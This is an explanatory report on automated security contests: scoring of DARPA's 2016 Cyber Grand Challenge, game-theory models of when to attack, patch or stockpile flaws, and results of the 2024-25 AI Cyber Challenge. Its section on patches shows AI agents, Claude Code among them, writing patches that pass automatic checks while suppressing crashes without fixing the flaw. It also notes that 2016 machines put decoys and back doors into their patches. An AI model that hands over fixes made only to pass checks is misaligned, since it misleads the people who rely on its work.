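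Other teams also lost points by defending. Davidson, who worked on Xandra, estimates the effect for each finalist in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, though the slides do not explain the method. The columns separate programs that somebody exploited from those that nobody exploited, where defence could only lose points.

| System | Points lost on programs never exploited | Points gained on exploited programs | Net effect of defending |
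|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 477 | 8,849 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | 13,441 | 15,071 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | 25,308 | 13,162 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | 10,901 | 473 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | 25,385 | 8,188 | −17,197 |
| Jima | 10,903 | 244 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | 27,971 | 3,280 | −24,690 |

Davidson's figure for Mechanical Phish's net loss is within 500 points of Team Shellphish's estimate. If each of the 62 programs that nobody exploited had been offline for one round, Mechanical Phish would have lost 12,400 points on them. Davidson's figure for those programs is about twice that, so roughly half the loss on them probably came from repeated submissions and from broken or slow patches.

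Mayhem finished 11,542 points above the simple idle score, and Davidson attributes a gain of 8,372 points to its defence. The two calculations may not be fully compatible, but together they suggest that choosing the right ten programs to patch helped Mayhem more than its attacks did.

### How firm the third place is

The idle machine would have taken third place by a small margin. Under the simple count, it finishes 4,048 points ahead of Mechanical Phish. If exploits had succeeded in another 41 program-rounds, raising the rate from 18 to 21 percent, and the other scores had stayed the same, it would have come fourth. With Team Shellphish's lower figure, the margin is only 1,226 points, or 13 program-rounds.

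The data may be missing some exploits that would have worked against an idle machine. A machine might have held an exploit back because every rival had already patched the program, while an idle machine would still have been running the original. Team Shellphish thinks this was rare, since Mayhem patched only ten programs and so left attackers a target for almost all the others. Running every submitted exploit against the original programs would help settle this, but neither recalculation did so.

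More seriously, both recalculations leave the other machines' scores unchanged. If Mechanical Phish had been the idle machine, its rivals would have kept the points they lost to its attacks. It captured 402 flags, an average of 67 from each rival. The victim lost about 100 points per flag if nobody else exploited the same program in that round, so the average rival could have gained up to 6,700 points. Team Shellphish's figures put the idle machine only 3,919 points ahead of Rubeus, so Rubeus might have overtaken it. The machines could also have behaved differently, since an opponent that never patched would have been an easy target for any system with a working exploit.

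Noise in the availability scores could also have changed the idle machine's place. The idle score assumes 100 percent availability, but Mechanical Phish's unpatched programs averaged 98.24 percent in their first rounds. At that average, the idle score would fall to about 253,950, just below the third-place score.

Price and colleagues blame part of the measurement problem on their use of elapsed time, and they advise future organisers to avoid it. Small variations in scheduling or network traffic made a large difference to services that finished quickly. Some programs also used so little memory that one extra block could reduce the availability score to zero. A competitor had asked for a separate filtering device for each program to limit interference between services, but DARPA refused, saying that defenders face shared load in the real world. The builders of Rubeus and Galactica told Team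 Shellphish that such interference had affected them too.

These doubts concern the idle machine's exact place more than the broader finding that five machines scored about as well as an idle one, or worse. Weak attackers and a heavy scoring penalty for patching can still explain that finding. All 82 programs contained planted flaws, but the referee in the final ran only the exploits that competitors produced, so a machine lost no points by ignoring a flaw that no machine could exploit.

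In the qualifying round, the organisers also ran proofs written by the programs' authors, and a machine that returned the original program scored zero. They dropped these proofs for the final because they expected patches to change in response to attacks, which would soon have made the proofs useless. They later acknowledged that keeping the proofs might have encouraged teams to defend and better shown how well they could patch.

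That choice had a large effect. If the authors' proofs had succeeded against every unpatched program in every round, an idle machine would have earned 142,200 points, far below last place. With no working patches from round 50 onward, Mayhem would have earned about 68,000 points in those rounds instead of 125,028, and would probably have lost the contest.

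## A game model of when to attack, patch or reuse a rival's exploit

The machines in the 2016 final chose between attacking and patching by rules their builders had set in advance, and Mechanical Phish lost points because its rule was poor. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to calculate such choices instead. Researchers first applied it to states, which face a similar choice when they discover a flaw in software that their rivals also use. They can protect everyone by reporting the flaw to the software's maker, or keep it secret to use in an attack.

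### Two early models in which someone attacks

*Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models two rival states that run the same software. A state that finds an unknown flaw chooses once whether to defend or attack. It can defend by reporting the flaw to the maker, who immediately fixes it for both states, or attack by keeping the flaw secret and building an exploit. The first state to attack gains 1 point and its victim loses 1. Neither state knows whether the other has already found the flaw.

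Suppose the two states are equally good at finding flaws and equally quick to attack. A state then has a one-in-two chance of finding the flaw first, and its rival has a one-in-two chance of missing it. If the state plans to attack and its rival plans to defend, the state is the only holder of the flaw a quarter of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.25. The same reasoning gives its other payoffs.

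| | Rival plans to attack | Rival plans to defend |
|---|---|---|
| **State plans to attack** | 0 | 0.25 |
| **State plans to defend** | −0.25 | 0 |

Attacking is worth 0.25 more than defending whatever the rival plans, so both states plan to attack. This pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither state could do better by changing only its own plan. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for anyone. Here both states would get the same expected payoff of zero if both defended.

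A state that is worse at finding flaws and slower to attack may do better by defending, but Moore and colleagues proved that mutual defence is never an equilibrium in this game. If the rival is certain to defend, planning to attack carries no risk, because at worst the rival gets the flaw fixed for both. In a second game, states only stockpile exploits, and criminals harm both countries while the flaw stays open. Mutual defence is stable in that game only if the criminals' harm is as large as the whole advantage of holding a secret exploit.

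Attacking becomes less attractive as the rival becomes more likely to find the same flaw. Moore and colleagues cite a measurement that people rediscovered about 8 percent of Microsoft flaws before those flaws became public. In the model, at a rediscovery rate of 10 percent, both states attack unless one is both far less skilled and more reluctant to attack.

Schramm, Alderson and colleagues (2012), in *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace*, added time to the problem. In their model, an exploit gains value as its holder develops it, but the rival may find the same flaw in the meantime. Each side learns at once when the other has found it, and the game ends at the first attack. If both sides know the flaw, both attack immediately. If only one side knows it, and its exploit's growth in value never speeds up, that side should wait only as long as

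growth in the exploit's value per period > rival's chance of finding the flaw × value of the rival's new exploit

For example, suppose an exploit gains 1 point of value per period until it reaches 5, the rival has a 20 percent chance per period of finding the flaw, and the rival's new exploit would be worth 1. Waiting one more period gains the holder 1 point, against an expected loss of 0.2 points, so the holder should wait until the exploit is worth 5.

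Waiting can therefore help a player in this model, but a forced delay hurts it because it cannot attack, patch or develop its exploit during that time. In an example with two equal players, the delayed player's expected payoff falls quickly from zero as the delay grows. Once the delay is long enough, even perfect discovery skill cannot make up for it. The report gives this threshold as five periods in its text but nine under its graph.

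Schramm and colleagues cite legal, policy and organisational limits as causes of delay and advise commanders to delegate authority so that units can act quickly. That advice favours systems that act without waiting for approval. But in their model, attacks never fail, hit the wrong target or bring retaliation, so acting hastily carries no risk.

Both results depend on the game ending after one attack or one patch. Schramm and colleagues conclude that deterrence fails because the first attack exposes the flaw and leaves the victim without an exploit to strike back with. The victim cannot reuse the attacker's exploit against the attacker in either model. A patch in these models also protects everyone at once, so nobody can attack machines that are still waiting for it. *HackAttack*, a conference paper on cyber conflict, criticises most games of this kind as too simple, partly because they often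 let every player see every action.

### Rounds, hidden knowledge and leaks

*How Shall We Play a Game?* (2017), by Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, removed several of these restrictions. Its authors included Brumley, one of Mayhem's builders, and members of Team Shellphish. Bao said in a Carnegie Mellon University article about her doctoral work that finding and patching bugs were already automatic but strategy was not. The model was meant to supply that strategy for both machines and states.

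The game has two players and many rounds. In each round, a player either knows about the flaw or does not, and its rival cannot see which. A player that does not know about the flaw must do nothing. A player that knows about the flaw can attack, patch, or stockpile, which means keeping the flaw secret for later. Releasing a patch makes the flaw public, after which a player with an exploit can either attack or do nothing.

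This allows sequences that the earlier models left out. Bao and colleagues cite a statement by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that it discloses 91 percent of the unknown flaws it finds, but they point out that the figure does not show whether the agency exploits any of them before or after disclosing them.

A player can obtain an exploit by finding a flaw independently, capturing an exploit that a rival has used, or working backwards from a patch. The last method, called patch-based exploit generation, starts by comparing the old and new versions of a program. Bao and colleagues cite earlier work that automated this for some programs.

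Five parameters describe each player.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Chance of finding the flaw independently in a given round |
| *q* | Chance of capturing an exploit used in the previous round and being able to reuse it |
| *h* | Share of the player's vulnerable machines that it has patched, a given number of rounds after the patch came out |
| *δ* | Rounds needed to build an exploit from a published patch |
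| *u* | Gain per round from attacking, before any patch is out |

The game is zero-sum, so the victim loses whatever the attacker gains. If both players attack in the same round before a patch is out, player 1 receives *u*₁ − *u*₂. After a patch is released, an attack works only on machines that still lack it, so player 1's attack should be worth *u*₁(1 − *h*₂). The paper's payoff table has *u*₁*h*₂ instead, which makes sense only if *h* means the share still unpatched. The formulas in its examples use *h* for both the patched and the unpatched share, but the written explanations make clear which player patches faster.

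Players cannot see what their rivals know, so each keeps an estimate *b* of the probability that the other has the exploit. After a round without an attack, the estimate becomes 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*), where *p* is the rival's chance of discovering the exploit. If the player attacked and saw no sign that the rival had captured the exploit, the estimate becomes 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that the rival captures it from an attack. With *b* = 0, *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.9, the estimate rises to about 90 percent after one round of attacking, compared with 1 percent after a round without an attack.

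Games with hidden knowledge are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to consider what the other believes, what the other thinks it believes, and so on without end. Bao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that both players know all ten parameters, so each can calculate the other's estimate. Their program works backwards from the last round and, for every possible situation, picks the action with the highest total of immediate and expected later payoffs, assuming that the rival also plays its best. In a poster, Bao and colleagues report that a 50-round game took ten seconds to solve. A machine in the 2016 final could have run such a calculation within a single round.

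In the model, once a player has released a patch, its rival should attack as soon as it has an exploit, because the first player already knows about the flaw and would learn nothing more about it from the attack. The first player therefore needs to finish installing the patch before the rival has built an exploit.

### A case in which both sides patch

Bao and colleagues found settings in which neither player attacks, contrary to the result of the 2010 model. Their example uses these values:

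| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the flaw per round | 80% | 1% |
| Gain per round from attacking | 2 | 20 |
| Chance of capturing a rival's exploit | 20% | 90% |
| Rounds needed to build an exploit from a patch | 20 | 20 |
| Rounds needed to finish patching | 10 | 10 |

Player 1 usually finds the flaw first. If it attacks, it gains 2 points, but there is a 90 percent chance that player 2 will hold the exploit in the next round. Player 1 loses 20 points each time player 2 attacks, so its expected loss in that round alone is about 18 points.

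If player 1 stockpiles the exploit, it gains nothing and stays exposed. Player 2 has almost a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw by itself within ten rounds.

If player 1 patches, player 2 receives the patch and needs 20 rounds to turn it into an exploit. By then player 1 has protected all its machines, so the exploit won't work against them. Player 1 also has no good time to attack after patching. If it attacks before its own machines are fully protected, player 2 will probably capture the exploit and use it against them, but by the time they are protected, player 2's machines are too.

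Bao and colleagues report that player 2 also patches if it finds the flaw, but they explain only player 1's choice. Player 2's restraint is harder to understand. An attack would gain it 20 points, with only a 20 percent chance that player 1 would capture the exploit, and each attack by player 1 would take 2 points from it. But with these values, player 2 finds the flaw before player 1 in only about one game in 400. Neither player attacks in this example mostly because player 1 finds nearly every flaw and has far more to lose.

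### What brings attack back

In the first variation, Bao and colleagues set the chance of exploit reuse to zero for both players and left everything else unchanged. Each player attacked from the moment it found the flaw until the end of the game. The explanation is that attacking always gains something, while stockpiling and doing nothing gain zero. That explanation leaves out patching, which player 1 might still prefer in a long game. After 11 rounds, the chance that player 2 has found the flaw independently exceeds 10 percent, and player 1 can then expect to lose more per round to player 2's attacks than the 2 points it gains.

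In the second variation, Bao and colleagues restored exploit reuse but made player 2 take 20 rounds to finish patching instead of 10. Player 1 then attacked. By the time player 1 had protected all its own machines, some of player 2's were still vulnerable, and player 2 could no longer hurt it with a captured exploit. They conclude that a player must be able to both capture exploits and patch quickly to keep its rival from attacking.

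Another example shows that releasing a patch can be preparation for an attack rather than a sign of peaceful intentions. Both players have a 50 percent chance per round of finding the flaw, but player 1 patches much faster. Player 1 gains only 1 point per attack and loses 20 when attacked, so it would lose heavily in an exchange while its own machines were vulnerable. Its best strategy is to release a patch, protect itself, and attack two rounds later while player 2 is still patching.

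Brumley gives a simpler example of exploit reuse in *Game Theory*, an article for his company, ForAllSecure. Blue has ten vulnerable computers and Red has three, and each compromised computer is worth one point. Without reuse, Blue can gain 3 points by attacking. If Red captures the exploit with probability *r* and uses it against all ten of Blue's computers, Blue can expect 3 − 10*r* points, which is negative when *r* is above 30 percent. Red still gains by attacking, because it would finish 7 points ahead even if Blue captured and reused its exploit every time.

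Brumley also argues that neither side should attack if they have equal numbers of computers and both can reuse exploits, but his point system does not support this. With equal numbers, the attacker gains points if its rival fails to capture the exploit and otherwise breaks even. In this simple version, exploit reuse deters only the side with more to lose. To deter Red, Brumley has Blue threaten Red's ally Orange, which has another ten vulnerable computers. Red would then risk 13 points to gain 10, but Blue's retaliation would hit a country that had not attacked it.

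Bao and colleagues also solved the fast-patching example for games of 1 to 15 rounds. In games of three rounds or more, player 1 patches in the first round and attacks from the third. In a two-round game, it attacks in the second round because player 2 has no later round in which to use a captured exploit. They conclude that players are more aggressive in shorter games, and that single-choice models favour attack because they leave out future losses. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one set of parameters. In the one-round game, player 1 only patches, although player 2 attacks.

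### The simulated strategic player

Bao and colleagues tested their approach on the public scores from the 2016 final. They replaced Mechanical Phish, which had attacked and patched almost immediately, with a simulated player called Strategic-Shellphish. For each program, they treated the six rival teams as a single opponent, estimated the parameters from earlier rounds and applied the calculated strategy to later ones.

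| Test | Rounds used for estimates | Original score | Simulated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 programs, rounds 80 to 95 | First 80 | 38,598.7 | 40,733.3 |
| Whole game | First 15 | 254,452 | 268,543 |

Both scores rose by about 5.5 percent. In the first test, the simulated player did better on five programs and no worse on the other six, and its total for the 11 programs was higher than any real team's. In the second test, it would have finished in second place, 1,499 points behind Mayhem.

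Bao and colleagues tested a simplified version of the model. The final was not zero-sum, because a victim could lose far more from a successful exploit than the attacker gained, so they calculated an equilibrium for the current round only. This left out the planning over several rounds that leads players to hold back in their examples. They also kept the rivals' recorded actions fixed, although a real rival might have attacked more if Mechanical Phish had left more programs unpatched.

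Much of the gain may have come simply from withdrawing some patches. After the first round with a patch, the simulated player had an exact measure of the patch's effect on availability and compared that loss with the expected loss from future exploits. This comparison requires an estimate of how often attacks will come, but no theory of how rivals will respond. In Team Shellphish's own recalculation, the simple rule of patching after attacking scored almost 3,000 points more than the strategic player. The two calculations used different methods, so the gap does not prove that the simple rule is better, but it leaves little evidence that game theory itself added anything.

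### Known opponents and rational play

The paper describing the model won the NSA's annual competition for the best scientific cybersecurity paper, chosen from 28 nominations, according to Arizona State University's *Changing the game*. But Brumley says the model's simplifying assumptions probably miss many real-world factors.

The model's most demanding assumption is that each player knows the other's parameters. States keep their cyber abilities secret, and even in the 2016 contest Team Shellphish greatly overestimated how many programs its rivals would exploit. Bao and colleagues left the effect of such errors on the best strategy to later work.

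Public parameters also give players a reason to deceive their rivals. Bao and colleagues give the example of a player that pretends to be weak by never attacking, which their model does not cover. Several machines in the 2016 final did try to mislead their rivals. Players in the model also learn nothing when a rival doesn't attack. If player 1 captures every attack and player 2 always attacks once it has an exploit, a round without an attack means that player 2 has no exploit, but the estimate *b* still rises.

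Rational play is a poor assumption for faulty software. *Autonomous Computer Security Game* (Bao, 2018) treats each player as an algorithm, with Mayhem and Mechanical Phish as examples. But Mechanical Phish withdrew sound patches en masse, which an opponent calculating its best moves would not have predicted.

The model also equates finding a flaw with having a working exploit, but Mechanical Phish often found an exploitable crash without producing an exploit. The model assumes that the players find flaws independently, but machines with similar tools may find the same flaws at about the same time. ForAllSecure says that if one side finds a flaw in two days with a public fuzzer, the other probably can too. This would make stockpiling riskier than it would be if the players found flaws independently.

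For conflicts between states, the zero-sum assumption may matter most. Under it, the model cannot represent an escalation that leaves both sides worse off, or safer software that benefits both.

### Later models

In *Disclose or Exploit?* (2020), Chen, Han and colleagues dropped the zero-sum assumption and let players learn about each other. Two countries compete over a series of flaws. For each flaw, a country decides whether to exploit it, and for how long, before disclosing it. The first to disclose earns a reward because its own companies and users become safer. After each flaw, each country observes the other's values, such as how long discovery took, and updates its estimates.

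The simulations used statistics from a RAND Corporation study of more than 200 exploits. The first day of exploitation was worth 1 point, and each later day was worth 5 percent less than the day before, so the total from exploitation could not exceed 20 points. Building an exploit subtracted about 6 points, and disclosing first added about 10. With these values, a country that took three times as long as its rival to find flaws did best by disclosing immediately, because it risked losing the disclosure reward by waiting.

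Chen and colleagues leave out attacks after disclosure, and their payoffs include no loss from being attacked, so a country in this model never holds back for fear that a rival will reuse its exploit against it. Learning is also easier in the model than in reality, where a state rarely finds out when a rival discovered a flaw.

In *The Cyber Alliance Game*, Benkő and Biczók (2024) extend the 2010 model by giving each state an alliance that rewards it for sharing a flaw. For two equally skilled states, attacking a rival that shares is worth 0.25 points, while sharing earns half the reward, so both states share once the reward is above 0.5. This equilibrium is less peaceful than mutual defence because the alliance may use the flaw to attack. Benkő and Biczók also leave out retaliation and assume that every attack succeeds. They criticise the model of Bao and colleagues for concentrating on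 algorithms and offering no high-level insight. But Bao and colleagues found that exploit reuse and fast patching can together discourage attack, a result that Benkő and Biczók's model cannot produce.

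## The AI Cyber Challenge of 2024 and 2025, in which machines competed side by side

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA's second competition, seven cyber reasoning systems worked on the same open-source code in isolated networks, and their results were compared only in the scoring. The competition did not involve exploit reuse, retaliation or the timing of attacks, which the game models tried to capture.

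DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Nearly 40 systems took part in the semifinal in August 2024. DARPA awarded the seven best teams $2 million each and a place in the final (DARPA, 2024). The final's scored round, scheduled to open on June 26, 2025, lasted about 143 hours. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the first prize of $4 million. Trail of Bits, a security company, won $3 million, and Theori, another security company, won $1.5 million.

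### Isolated systems, shared proofs

*PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated repair, explains that the builders could no longer interact with their deployed systems once the round opened.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) describes how the organisers tested patches. While a task was open, each system sent proofs of vulnerability and patches to the referee, which checked that each patch applied to the code and that the program still built and passed its functional tests. After the deadline, the organisers grouped the proofs by the flaw they triggered. A patch earned points for a flaw only if it stopped every proof in that flaw's group, including those from rival teams and the organisers.

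For example, suppose team A proves the flaw in the first section's name service with a 24-character name, then writes a patch that rejects names longer than 20 characters. The patch stops team A's own proof, so it looks sound. But a name of exactly 20 characters still overruns the space by one. If team B has proved the flaw with such a name, team A's patch fails and earns nothing.

The organisers adopted this rule because the semifinal had required a system to prove a flaw itself before it could score for repairing it. Zhang and colleagues explain that this requirement disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but weak at discovery. Pooling the proofs let a system score for repairing a flaw that only a rival had proved. It also made weak patches riskier. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) says the change rewarded patches that removed the cause of a flaw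 over patches that filtered out one particular input.

Systems in the challenge could not aim a proof at a particular rival's patch, because they could not see rivals' patches and the organisers ran the tests after the deadline. Some accounts still make the shared testing sound like combat. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post by the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, describes competitors as trying to find flaws in each other's patches. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a team's proofs could defeat rivals' patches and lower their accuracy.

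At most, a system could submit many different proofs of one flaw, some of which might break a rival's patch. Duplicate proofs did not count against accuracy, but the referee scored only the last one submitted, so a late duplicate lowered the value of the team's own discovery. The organisers also ran the same proofs against the team's own patch. Zhang and colleagues found that every team tried to filter out duplicates and submitted each new proof as soon as it could. There is no sign that any team used proofs to attack rivals' patches.

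### The tasks

The final had 48 scored tasks and five unscored ones, which is why some accounts give a total of 53. The scored tasks were based on 24 real projects written in C or Java, ranging from libexif, an image library with 16,000 lines of code, to Wireshark, a network analysis tool with 4.9 million. The organisers planted 63 flaws in these projects, most of them modelled on flaws that people had found in real software.

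In 16 of the scored tasks, a system had 12 hours to search a whole codebase for flaws. In the other 32, it received a proposed change to the code and had six hours to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. These tasks were narrower but closer to daily software maintenance, where developers review each change before accepting it.

Every scored task came with at least one harness, a small program that feeds input to the code under test. A proof was an input that reliably crashed the code when fed through a harness. The systems also had to judge whether each of 13 reports of suspected flaws, like those that automatic code scanners produce, was correct. Eight of the reports were correct and five were false.

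Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers held three unscored practice rounds between April and June so that teams could find faults in their systems.

### How the referee awarded points

| Submission | Points if sent at once | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 |
| Correct verdict on a report | 1 | 0.5 |
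| Bundle | Up to 7 | Depends on its parts |

For proofs, patches and verdicts, the value fell steadily with time:

value = full points × (0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time))

Teams used a bundle to claim that two or more submissions, each a proof, patch or report, concerned the same flaw. A correct pairing of a proof and a patch earned half their combined value, and linking a report added up to 3 points. A wrong pairing lost the team as much as a correct one would have earned. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers set the weights by how much work each submission would save a software developer, or waste if it was wrong.

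The organisers then multiplied the total for each task by an accuracy factor,

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of a team's counted submissions that were accurate. The factor hardly punished occasional mistakes. A team that was right 90 percent of the time lost about a hundredth of one percent of its points, and one that was right half the time lost 6 percent. At 10 percent accuracy, which a system might have if it submitted guesses in bulk, the loss was 66 percent.

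Suppose a system searching a whole codebase submits a proof after three hours and a working patch after six. The proof earns 1.75 points, the patch 4.5, and a bundle of the two 3.125, for a total of 9.375. If the referee rejected an earlier patch, three of the system's four submissions were accurate, and the accuracy factor reduces the total to 9.34. If a rival's proof defeats the patch, the system loses the patch's 4.5 points and usually the bundle's points too.

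A system that submitted nothing in the AI Cyber Challenge scored zero, whereas an idle machine would have come third in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. The newer competition had no running services to protect, so a patch that took hours to write caused no downtime.

### What the systems found and repaired

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws, which gives 77 and 61 percent, and accounts based on that announcement still use the lower figures. DARPA's corrected page wrongly describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws the systems identified, when that share is 80 percent.

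| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Nearly 40 | 7 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Most of the improvement between the two rounds was in finding flaws, but the rounds are not directly comparable because the tasks changed as well as the systems. The semifinal used five projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx, and teams needed a lot of engineering to make their systems work with each one. For the final, the organisers adopted the standard format of OSS-Fuzz, an existing framework for fuzzing open-source projects.

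The totals also combine the work of seven systems, none of which came close to them in every category. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that its system, which placed second, found 28 flaws and patched 19.

Nobody had planted the 18 real flaws, of which six were in C code and 12 in Java. The teams supplied 11 patches for them. The maintainers of one C project had independently found and fixed one of the flaws. Zhang and colleagues, working from the competition database, count 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched, and do not explain the difference. By their descriptions, nearly all the Java flaws made a program run out of memory or exhaust its call stack. Such a flaw can stop a service but does not by itself let an attacker take it over.

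Language models seem to have made a real difference in finding flaws. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel on the same tasks and found that the finalists had proved 22 planted flaws that the fuzzers missed. Fifteen of these were in tasks built around a code change, where a model could read the change and write an input for it directly. Others lay behind compressed data or strict file formats that random alterations rarely get through. Neither the fuzzers nor the finalists could prove two flaws in curl that involved encryption or similar calculations, partly because the models kept getting the calculations wrong.

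Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. DARPA gives a cost of about $152 per task, and its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as one successful proof, patch, report check or bundle. The presentation lists total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing that total by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, but the points awarded can account for fewer than 1,000. DARPA's count therefore probably includes duplicate proofs, which the referee accepted but gave no points. Dividing the same spending by the 43 planted flaws patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. This overstates the cost of a single repair, since several systems often repaired the same flaw and the money also paid for their other work, but it is closer to what the contest as a whole spent to get a flaw fixed.

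### What decided the ranking

Zhang and colleagues break down the final scores as follows. The last column shows how many points the accuracy factor removed, and the other columns already reflect that deduction.

| Team | Final score | Proofs | Patches | Report checks | Bundles | Lost to inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 0.6 |
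| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 16.3 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

Team Atlanta scored almost 80 percent more than Trail of Bits, mostly because its system kept running. The organisers released the tasks in seven phases. Trail of Bits and Theori kept pace early on, then largely stopped scoring after the third and fourth phases. A Wireshark task in the third phase probably caused this. Wireshark came with 47 harnesses, and building them all took about a terabyte of disk space, enough to crash a system that did not manage its storage carefully. Zhang and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because the teams had sent the organisers only part of their records.

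Lacrosse's system failed more completely. Its builders traced the failure to the machine that scheduled its work, which ran out of memory and never recovered. After that, the system produced only proofs of a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them. The rules did not penalise working duplicates, so these did not lower the team's accuracy, but they earned no points.

The systems that kept running had faults too. A submission error in 42-b3yond-6ug's system lost the team most of its patch points, although the team had the second-highest score for proofs. Shellphish, the team behind Mechanical Phish in 2016, had built 53 components and set its language-model budget incorrectly. Even the winning system failed, without warning, on every task based on one Java project.

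Trail of Bits finished second because of the accuracy penalty. Theori was ahead of it before the penalty, but sent bursts of invalid submissions on a few tasks and finished 8.7 points behind. Fuzzing Brain, more than 90 percent of whose code came from a language model, also lost points for invalid submissions.

Basic techniques, namely parallel fuzzing and fairly simple patching agents, could have handled about half of the planted flaws. Many of these flaws came in the later phases, when several systems were no longer working. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck was combining the techniques into a system that kept working by itself, rather than the techniques themselves.

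Some failures were mundane. One flaw in the Linux component systemd caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof up to 100 times, but some systems tested their proofs once, saw no crash and discarded them. Money was rarely the limit, as five of the seven teams spent less than a quarter of their language-model budgets.

Software faults also stopped or crippled leading machines in 2016, without any action by opponents. The newer teams had three practice rounds and far better tools, but most still found it harder to keep their systems running unattended for six days than to find flaws.

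### Patches that passed every check and were still wrong

An automatic check can show that a proof no longer crashes the program and that the functional tests still pass. Team Atlanta calls a patch that meets this standard only "likely correct". In Java, for example, a patch can wrap the whole program in code that catches every error, so that no crash appears but the flaw remains. DARPA's guide gives a similar example from C, where a patch could stop a program from releasing the same memory twice by never releasing any memory. The rules barred such repairs, and people reviewed the patches after the round.

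Working outside the contest, Zhang and colleagues measured the problem by testing two patching agents on the planted flaws. One was a component of Team Atlanta's system and the other was Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Experts then read every patch that had passed the automatic checks.

| | Patches that passed automatic checks | Wrong on human review |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta's component | 57 | 26 (46%) |
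| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) |

Each agent appeared to have repaired more than 80 percent of the 63 flaws when judged by the automatic checks alone, but had actually repaired about half.

Many wrong patches suppressed the crash without fixing its cause. When a program looped endlessly, an agent would often cap the number of repetitions. Other patches fixed one route to the flaw but missed the rest, and better proofs from rivals could expose some of these. Proofs are less useful when a patch stops the crash but changes what the program does. One patch to an image library produced wrong colours along the edges of pictures, and no functional test covered this. Another stopped systemd from freeing memory twice but introduced a memory leak.

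The finalists mostly did better than these two agents. Zhang and colleagues found that 84 percent of Team Atlanta's submitted patches were accurate, as were 79 percent of Trail of Bits' and 100 percent of Shellphish's. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting. Theori and Fuzzing Brain scored 32 and 23 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with the human review, because a redundant patch also counted as inaccurate, and Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted many invalid patches on one or two tasks. Shellphish's score may also be partly due to strict filtering and to which flaws it happened to patch.

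An unsupervised defender can judge its repairs only by automatic checks. If it behaved like the two test agents, it would wrongly treat four or five of every ten repairs as finished, and some of those would leave a flaw that the next attack could exploit.

### What the contest can show about opponents

The contest provides evidence on one quantity in the game models, the chance that a rival independently finds the same flaw. A proof earned at most 2 points, and a system could score only once per flaw, so the teams' 358 points for proofs represent at least 179 discoveries. Even counting all 25 real flaws reported by Zhang and colleagues, the systems found at most 79 different flaws, so on average at least two systems found each one. By comparison, the rediscovery rate cited with the 2010 model of rival states was only about 8 percent for Microsoft flaws.

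The contest's design made it likely that different systems would find the same flaws. All the systems searched the same code at the same time through the same harnesses, half of the flaws were in or near a marked change, and the teams used many of the same language models. Real attackers choose where to look, so their findings may overlap less. If automated attackers did overlap this much in practice, anyone keeping a flaw secret would run a high risk that others would find it too.

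The speed figures are also useful, with limits. The 45-minute average is slower than in the 2016 final, where a machine could patch a small program within a round of about six minutes, but the programs in 2025 were real and much larger. Building Wireshark once took about eight minutes on the researchers' test machine. Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes of work per flaw, and in at least one case building Wireshark took most of that time. As a result, the system failed to produce a patch that one of its own agents could write under laboratory conditions. The 45 minutes also exclude the time to install a patch on the machines that need it, which is decisive in the game models.

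Rivals' proofs test a patch better than a team's own proof does, but the attacks never change. A live attacker could read the patch, look for what it missed and try again, as in the exchange over the name service, but nobody in the AI Cyber Challenge could do this. The contest also went no further than crashing the program, so it does not show whether the systems could have turned their proofs into working break-ins. Its rules banned the decoys, back doors and other added functions that machines had put into their patches in 2016. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests could let systems attack competitors' patches.

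If a large program could fill a system's disk by accident, an opponent in a real exchange who knew about the weakness might cause the same failure on purpose. The isolated networks kept the finalists from trying this, and DARPA would have disqualified any team that tampered with the referee.

### The systems after the contest

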